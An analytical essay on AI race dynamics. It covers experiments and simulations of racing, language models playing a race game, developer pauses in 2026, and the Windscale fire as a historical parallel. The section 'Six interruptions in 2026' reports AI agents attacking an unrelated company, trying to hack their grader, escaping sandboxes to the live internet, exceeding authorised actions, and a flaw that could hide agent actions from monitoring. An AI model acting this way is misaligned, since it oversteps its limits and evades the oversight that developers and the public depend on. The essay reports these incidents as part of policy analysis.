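Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions publicly, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the results. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they played Unsafe.

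Neither prediction was right. Participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behavior in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10% treatment, in which people played Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this rate differs significantly from those in the other two treatments. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the summary statistics are clear.) But the 10% treatment ran later and with different participants, 69% of whom were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is not significant.

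So a ninefold increase in the maximum risk had at most a modest effect, whereas competitors in most race models respond strongly to the size of the danger. The small stakes may explain part of the difference, because someone who can lose only a few pounds has little reason to calculate carefully.

### How players reacted to their rivals

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for what did predict Unsafe choices. Such a search gives weaker evidence than a registered test, because some patterns turn up by chance.

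The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who had just played Safe and was about level with the rival, the rival's Unsafe move would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

The effect of position is harder to interpret. When both players had just played Safe, players were less likely to play Unsafe the further ahead they were (−0.296 per step, p = 0.048). But this result is only just significant, and if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

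The effect also depends on the player's own last move. The following table adds up the paper's coefficients for each combination of moves. The paper gives no margin of error for the last three sums.

| Moves in the last round | Coefficient for each step ahead | What one step ahead does to a 50% chance of playing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | Falls to 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | Falls to 48% |
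| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | Rises to 54% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | Rises to 55% |

Players who have just played Safe tend to take more risk when they are behind, while those who have just played Unsafe tend to take more risk when they are ahead. The paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore too general.

The data might understate the effect of position. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many of the people who were most inclined to play Unsafe anyway. Controlling for a player's first-round choice, a rough measure of that inclination, makes the coefficient for position more negative. But the experiment didn't assign positions at random, so it can't show how large the true effect is. Fernández Domingos and Han present these results as associations, not causal effects. In the type of regression they preregistered, the effects of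 the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and of position (p = 0.064) both narrowly miss significance.

Even if the link between falling behind and Unsafe play were solid, fear of losing might not explain it. A player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points a round, worth about 3 pence, without risking a setback. In a race where an unsafe winner harms everyone, a player who is behind would have different motives.

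### Players who gain by staying behind

To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

As players imitate successful strategies, the most common strategy becomes Always Unsafe when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60%, and Conditionally Safe when it is 90%. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can beat it by playing Unsafe once. That rival finishes half a step ahead, and in a nine-round race its risk of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum is 90%.

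At the 90% maximum, a player can earn more by losing the race than by tying. Against a rival that always plays Unsafe, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind throughout, never faces a setback, and earns 16.6 points over nine rounds. If it had played Unsafe from the start, it would have tied, with an expected score of only 6.8 points.

This laggard gives up the prize because winning is dangerous, which makes sense only when the harm is private. If a setback wiped out both players' earnings, as a disaster does in most race models, staying behind would give no protection. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an excluded rival would give up in a race that threatened everyone.

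The model's predictions are also much more extreme than what people did. With strong imitation, it predicts Unsafe play about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, but people played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The predictions are closer to the data if imitation is weak and players often switch strategy at random. But Fernández Domingos and Han chose those settings to fit the data, so the closer match doesn't confirm the model.

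### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check of the human experiment.

The next table shows how often each model and the human participants played Unsafe in the first five rounds.

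| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average but reaches it in a different way. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move and measured how much the predictions relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of this reliance for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the closest to people in this respect, at 51%.

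The language models also differed from one another in how they responded to danger. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level. Human behavior varied much more from one person to the next. Pham and his co-authors sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two.

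Pham and his co-authors told some models that the company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the least cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. A simulated race may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than the incentives of the game.

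### Races with three to five companies

Pham and co-authors extended the game to more than two companies, but tested only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. Adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt, so these figures don't isolate the effect of competition.

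GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were almost the same in all three positions. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order for GPT-5-nano reversed, with 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place. Pham and his co-authors suspect this is the selection problem again, because playing Unsafe often puts a company in the lead. In the human races too, winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

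It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and his co-authors tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The seven models may do better, but moves that look correct don't prove that they understood the race.

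### What other contests show about laggards

Economists have run many experiments on tournaments in which the best performer takes the prize. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of this work, people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the effect depends on the details of the contest. Few of these experiments involve a technology race over many rounds, but Fernández Domingos and Han cite a patent-race experiment by Zizzo (2002) as an exception.

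Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied contests in which two people simultaneously choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and one may start with a lead. In their theory, the choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed and fail together. Participants in their laboratory mostly behaved as predicted.

A simplified calculation shows why the second factor matters. Suppose a risky strategy adds normally distributed luck with variance σ² to a player's score without changing its average. The leader wants the final margin to vary as little as possible. Its variance is σ² if only the laggard takes the risk and 2σ²(1 − ρ) if both do, where ρ is the correlation between their results. The leader should copy the laggard's gamble when ρ is above one half, and play safe otherwise.

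Excluding a rival might lead the two sides to take different technical approaches, so that their gambles would no longer succeed or fail together. In this calculation, the leader would then have less reason to match the laggard's risks. But "risk" here means an uncertain score, not a chance of disaster, so the result applies to safety only if the uncertain approaches are also the dangerous ones.

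Taking a risk can also change how hard people compete. Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2008), in *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, analyzed contests in which players first choose how much risk to take and then how much to invest. In the related experiment, people adjusted their investment to the risk already taken, mostly in line with theory. An experiment that recorded only the choice between safe and unsafe methods would miss this adjustment.

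Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favorable to the theory. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017) examined professional teams that competed over two stages from unequal starting positions. In theory, leaders would have more to gain from effort in the second stage and might sabotage their rivals, while laggards would take more risk at the end because they had nothing to lose. The data supported none of these predictions. Laggards did not show the desperate gambling that some race models expect of a capable, hostile laggard, and leaders did not show the greater motivation that would discourage a laggard.

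### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams represent the United States, China and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

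The teams are trying to build AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice.

No team ever delayed deploying such a system because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew about AI risk. This result bears most directly on the buffer claim, and it seems to count against the hope that leaders will use a lead for caution. But several teams often reached the technology together on the last turn, so they had no lead to use. The rules also gave each team its own conditions for victory, and waiting on the last turn would have meant giving up the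 goal of the game.

The games offer some support for the provocation claim. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from getting the technology first. The attacker was usually a government and its companies acting together. Most race models leave out such attacks, so they may understate the danger of a wide and visible gap.

In the games, cutting off chip supplies usually slowed AI progress without stopping it, and increased instability and mistrust. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the seizure of Taiwan's chip factories. In other games, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, which slowed the American companies. These cases are the closest the games came to testing exclusion. But players chose when to cut off supplies,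 often when relations were already bad, so the instability can't be attributed to the cut-offs alone.

Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one side usually broke them in secret. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. In race-model terms, such a guarantee would lower enmity, because a state could lose the race and still control its own country.

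### How far to trust the games

The players were not a random sample. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. In the others, an existing group arranged to play, usually after hearing of the game by word of mouth. These groups included university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. At least 39 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. About half of the games took place in Britain, and players had to guess how Chinese leaders would act.

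Gruetzemacher, Avin and their co-author James Fox also helped design the game, ran the sessions, decided the outcomes and interpreted them. They acknowledge that this could have biased the stories. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and for most findings they write that something happened "often" or "usually" without giving a count. The games are good for finding moves that a model has left out, such as an attack by the runner-up, but they can't show how likely those moves are.

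### An experiment that would test exclusion

None of these studies compares races where one side has shut out the other with races where it has not. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could make this comparison with a few changes.

The first change would make the disaster shared, with the winner's share of Unsafe moves setting the probability that both players lose everything. The game would also drop the payments for each round, so a player who was behind would gain only a better chance of winning from an Unsafe move. The experimenters could then set enmity through the loser's payment. With a prize of 100, paying the loser 60 after a safe race gives an enmity of 0.4, and paying 10 gives 0.9.

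The second change would create the capability gap before the race. A computer would give one randomly chosen player a tool worth a head start of one or three steps. Luck would then decide who led, rather than a player's inclination to play Unsafe.

Each leader would then say whether to share the tool, which would make the players level, or withhold it. A coin toss would decide whether the leader's answer counted or whether the computer made the choice at random. The rival would learn who had decided and what the decision was, but would not see the leader's answer if the computer had decided. This allows four comparisons:

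| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Computer shares the tool, or computer withholds it | The effect of a gap that is nobody's fault |
| Leader withholds the tool, or computer withholds it | The effect of being shut out on purpose |
| Head start of one step, or three | Whether a longer lead makes leaders safer and laggards give up |
| Loser receives 60, or 10 | The effect of enmity set by the payoffs |

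The second comparison should include only leaders who said they would withhold the tool. Otherwise the leaders who shut out their rivals might be more aggressive to begin with, and the rivals might be reacting to how those leaders played rather than to being shut out.

If the buffer claim is right, leaders with a longer head start should play Safe more often. If the provocation claim is right, laggards whom the leader shut out should play Unsafe more often than laggards who are equally far behind by chance. Both could happen, so the experimenters would also have to compare how often the races ended in disaster. Before the race, the experimenters could ask each player how many points they would give up to take ten away from the rival. The answers would show whether deliberate exclusion raises enmity beyond the level set by the payoffs.

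Such an experiment would need more participants than Fernández Domingos and Han had. In their data, the share of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points across participants. If laggards varied as much here and half the leaders chose to withhold the tool, about 540 pairs, roughly three times their number, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of deliberate exclusion. Even with a prize of £20 instead of £2, payments would total less than £18,000.

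Volunteers playing for £20 are very different from governments, so the experiment could show the direction of an effect but not its size in a real race. It also has only two players, one of whom stands for a whole consortium. A later version could let two players pool their steps against an excluded third, to test whether former rivals act as a single player.

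## The record of states and AI developers

Developers and governments have far more at stake than volunteers playing for a few pounds in an experiment. But nobody assigns their positions in the race at random, and several things usually change at once, so it is easier to see how careful they are than to tell why.

### A promise to pause that depends on a lead

Anthropic's own rules now link its restraint to its lead over competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

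Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

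Anthropic's new promise to pause applies only if the company has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In that case, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

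Anthropic has made a separate promise for a race in which everyone is careful. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. It has promised nothing for a close race with at least one careless competitor. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which is weaker than a commitment.

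In the one-shot race, the leader's safety rises steadily with its lead. Anthropic's promise works more like a switch, so a slightly longer lead either changes nothing or brings the whole promise into force. The promise also depends on Anthropic's lead over every competitor, including American ones. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, gives Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Anthropic's closest rivals are therefore American, so pushing China further back would not bring the promise into force. The calculation in which four teams shut out a fifth but keep competing with each other had the same result.

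The demand for clear evidence could also be hard to meet. If exclusion led Chinese developers to hide their best models, Anthropic could have a long lead and be unable to show it.

### Six interruptions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members for the group and tried to break into the program grading it.

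OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also attributes these steps to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The new security rules caused significant costs and delays, and the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Sam Altman presented the pause as a matter of principle, since OpenAI had committed to step in when its models' capabilities began to outpace its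 ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

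Three weeks later METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

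The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, it reported that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November, it postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model.

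| When in 2026 | What the developer held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: a model called Mythos | About four months | A lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| Summer | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| Summer | Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins during tests |
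| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Worrying internal tests |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

### Did the leaders pause because they were ahead?

The four interruptions between the summer and the end of September all followed an incident or a bad test result. Most race models can't easily account for this, because the competitors in them know from the start how dangerous the technology is, while real developers find out as they go. Fudenberg and Koh's game comes closest, because the leader in it slows down once it believes the hazard is high enough, however far ahead it is.

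A developer can also learn from a rival's accident. In September, Amodei called for slower development because of the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He also thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. If he is right, a month of lead adds much more to safety at some stages of a race than at others, whereas in the one-shot race it always adds the same amount.

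The delay of Mythos is the best evidence that a lead lets a developer be more cautious. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter hostile to Anthropic, quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that holding the model back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The buffer claim predicts this. But Amodei was describing his own company's sacrifice months afterwards, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have released Mythos sooner if a rival had been closer.

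OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence for the opposite view. It stopped twice even though, by Amodei's estimate, it was at most a few months ahead of its nearest rival, if it was ahead at all. Those pauses were short. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, while the Mythos delay lasted four months. This is consistent with the idea that any developer will stop briefly after a fright, but only one with a comfortable lead will stop for long, though six cases from two companies are far too few to establish it.

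The November delay lies between these. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The delay probably reduces the lead by less than this, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. But a week's delay now means more lost progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

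### Outside pressure and the problem of checking

Anthropic was under heavy criticism when it announced the November delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had left. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

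According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The protest and the coalition's statement came later, so they can't have caused the original decision, although they may have influenced how Amodei presented it. Earlier pressure could still have caused the decision. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over safety before Amodei wrote his September essay, and Alberto thinks the resignation had already made safety a mainstream concern.

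Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay was announced. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about safety, because a major index was adding the shares and index funds had to buy them at that day's close. If investors do reward restraint, a developer loses less by investing in safety than race models assume, which was Miles Brundage's objection to the one-shot race.

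It is also hard to verify that a pause took place. Anthropic never published the original start date for pretraining and will decide for itself when its precautions are good enough. Tech Trenches argues that something did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic released new models in September and again ten days before its shares began trading. Some releases did stop; *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a hold on the general release of new advanced models.

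Independent evaluators inside the companies could settle such questions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi welcomes the promise but complains that the companies have not given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. A rival deciding whether to hold back would want better proof than this, and an excluded rival would have fewer ways to get it.

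### Slowing down while pulling ahead

Amodei wants the United States to slow its own developers and keep its lead over China. Besides the chip controls, he wants better protection against distillation and model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits to a related tension in Anthropic's own strategy. A company at the front can do more to pull others towards good practice, but it also speeds up the whole field by being there.

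*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, uses Roussel and his co-authors' model to criticise the September plan. Its author calls the plan a "Subversion document", after the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The author argues that Subversion ends in the model when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips does not increase that fear. This is correct but incomplete, because a wider gap makes Subversion less dangerous. In the earlier example, widening the gap from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut the risk from 2.7% to 0.4%, because the racing laggard would hardly ever win.

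A country's lead also limits how long it can wait. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. If each wait shortened the lead by its full length, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations of models at 90 days, or three at 60. These figures exaggerate the loss, because Chinese developers who draw on American advances would slow down as well. Anthropic is starting by trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety research.

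Neither government has shown much interest in a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, the winner's advantage in Roussel and his co-authors' model would be close to its maximum, making a joint pause harder to reach. But in September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the two governments can evidently exchange some safety information while the chip controls remain in place.

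### Being behind and being shut out

Chinese developers are both behind and excluded, so their safety record alone can't show which of the two affects it. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offer a comparison because they have trailed the leading American developers, but no government denies them chips.

Outside experts grade companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The grades below come from two editions published in 2025.

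| Developer | Position | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At or near the front | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | At or near the front | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | At or near the front | C− | C |
| xAI | Behind | D | D |
| Meta | Behind | D | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Behind and excluded | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Behind and excluded | F | D |
| Alibaba | Behind and excluded | Not graded | D− |

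In the December edition, nearly all the difference is between the leaders and everyone else. xAI and Meta, which can buy all the chips they can afford, did about as badly as the Chinese companies, which suggests that exclusion adds little to the effect of being behind. In the July edition, the Chinese companies did clearly worse than those two, which would have supported a different conclusion. Because the result changed so much in five months, it is weak evidence.

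The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute cautioned in July that voluntary disclosure is less customary among Chinese companies, and that they rely less on self-imposed rules because the state already regulates them. Developers in China must pass a government security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public, but the assessment mostly covers forbidden content. Since January 2026, California has required large developers, including Meta and xAI, to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, which no Chinese law requires.

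The same difference appears in voluntary promises. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Meta, xAI and Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework. Meta and xAI did so in 2025. That December, METR counted twelve companies with such a framework, none of them Chinese. But the French developer Mistral had made the same promise and was not among the twelve either. Mistral is behind in the race and has a much smaller budget than Meta, but nobody has excluded it, so a shortage of money and staff could explain the missing frameworks just as well as exclusion could.

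A published framework doesn't guarantee careful practice. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and didn't publish one until August. Zvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem because they don't depend on disclosure. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. But the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Center would have had to include Meta's and xAI's models to separate the effect of exclusion from the effect of being behind. As a government body, it also had an interest in showing that American models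 were better.

All of these results predate the models of 2026, and none compares the same developer before and after its exclusion. That comparison is hardly possible, because the chip controls began in October 2022, before most companies anywhere had started testing for catastrophic risks.

### Britain loses its partner

The United States' exclusion of Britain from nuclear collaboration is a much older case with a fuller record. The two countries worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and in 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to continue the collaboration after the war. Two years later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it a crime to give secret nuclear information to any foreign country, including allies. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreement.

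Despite Britain's exclusion, a small group of its ministers decided in secret in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. To make plutonium, engineers built two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the coast of north-west England. Each was a large block of graphite with uranium fuel in channels, and fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel.

Neutrons from the fuel displace atoms in the graphite, and this stores energy in it. If the graphite releases this energy suddenly, it can become dangerously hot. After an unexpected release in 1952, the operators heated the piles from time to time to let the energy out under control. Pile 1 caught fire during one of these operations in October 1957. It burned until the operators flooded it with water on 11 October. The authorities then banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland because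 the milk contained radioactive iodine.

Demand for bomb material had been rising for several years. In 1954 the government decided to develop a hydrogen bomb, and wanted to test one before an international test ban could prevent it. The piles had to produce tritium for the new weapon as well as plutonium, although they were not designed for that. The operators had also lengthened the interval between controlled releases, which left more energy in the graphite.

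### How much of the risk came from exclusion?

Britain would have moved with some haste even without the US Atomic Energy Act. British ministers approved the first plutonium pile in December 1945, eight months before the Act became law. In her official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), Margaret Gowing describes the decision to build a bomb as almost instinctive. British leaders still thought of their country as a great power and felt that a great power had to have every major new weapon.

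Exclusion probably strengthened that feeling. According to a colleague's later recollection, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told ministers in October 1946 that Britain must have a bomb because he did not want any successor to be spoken to the way the American secretary of state had just spoken to him. In the race models' terms, Britain was the laggard and its enmity had risen, but it can't have risen very far, since Britain had no reason to fear what the United States would do with its lead.

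The loss of American information also mattered, but its effects were mixed. The British knew too little about graphite that had spent years in a reactor, and the Act restricted what American engineers could tell them. But the British engineers chose air cooling, which later fed the fire, partly for safety. They knew about the water-cooled reactors at Hanford in Washington State and feared that such a reactor might run out of control if its water supply failed.

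Britain gained one safety measure from the United States despite the Act. A limited agreement in January 1948 reopened exchanges on some subjects, including health and safety. After visiting America that year, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on filters for the Windscale chimneys because he had heard that a reactor at Oak Ridge was giving off radioactive particles. His colleagues thought the filters were a waste of money, but during the 1957 fire the filters trapped much of the contamination. A country that wants to deny a rival its weapons technology can evidently still share safety knowledge, and both sides may welcome it.

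The immediate causes of the fire were local. The official inquiry under William Penney concluded that the operators had heated the pile a second time too soon and too fast. Their instruments were not in the hottest parts of the pile, and they had no proper manual for the operation. Lorna Arnold's official history, *Windscale 1957* (1992), places these mistakes in the context of an organisation with too few experts and too many urgent tasks. Exclusion added to the load because Britain had to do alone what the allies had once done together. The decision to build a hydrogen bomb and a civil nuclear industry at the same time also added to it.

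### The price of getting back in

The British government hoped that a successful hydrogen bomb would persuade the United States to restore its partnership with Britain. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow the United States to share weapons information, but only with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing their own nuclear weapons. Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a defence agreement that July.

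The route to readmission therefore rewarded speed. A laggard that expects to rejoin a consortium by showing what it can build has an extra reason to hurry. Amodei's coalition would admit countries that met its standards. If those standards concerned safety, the incentive would be better, because excluded countries could gain entry by improving safety. The effect would depend largely on whether a rival believed that safety would decide its admission.

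Wanting to rejoin also made Britain less open. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that Penney's full report would damage American confidence in Britain just as the talks were going well, so he published only a summary. The full report did not become public until 1988.

### The missing comparison

It is hard to say how much safer Windscale would have been if Britain had kept its access to American technology. The United States' own record suggests some caution about blaming the exclusion. The Windscale fire released roughly 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine by early estimates and about twice that by later ones. The reconstruction of Hanford's releases puts the American plant's total at roughly 700,000 curies, most of it in 1945, when the United States had no serious rival left in the race for the bomb. Hanford released the iodine during ordinary production rather than in an accident,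 but the United States accepted a great deal of risk to produce plutonium quickly, even though it was well ahead and nobody had excluded it.

Comparing Britain before and after 1958 cannot separate the effect of renewed cooperation on reactor safety from the effect of the Windscale fire, because cooperation resumed within a year of the fire. After the fire, the government closed both Windscale piles for good, and in 1959 Parliament created a licensing system for civil nuclear sites. These changes would have made reactors safer even without cooperation.
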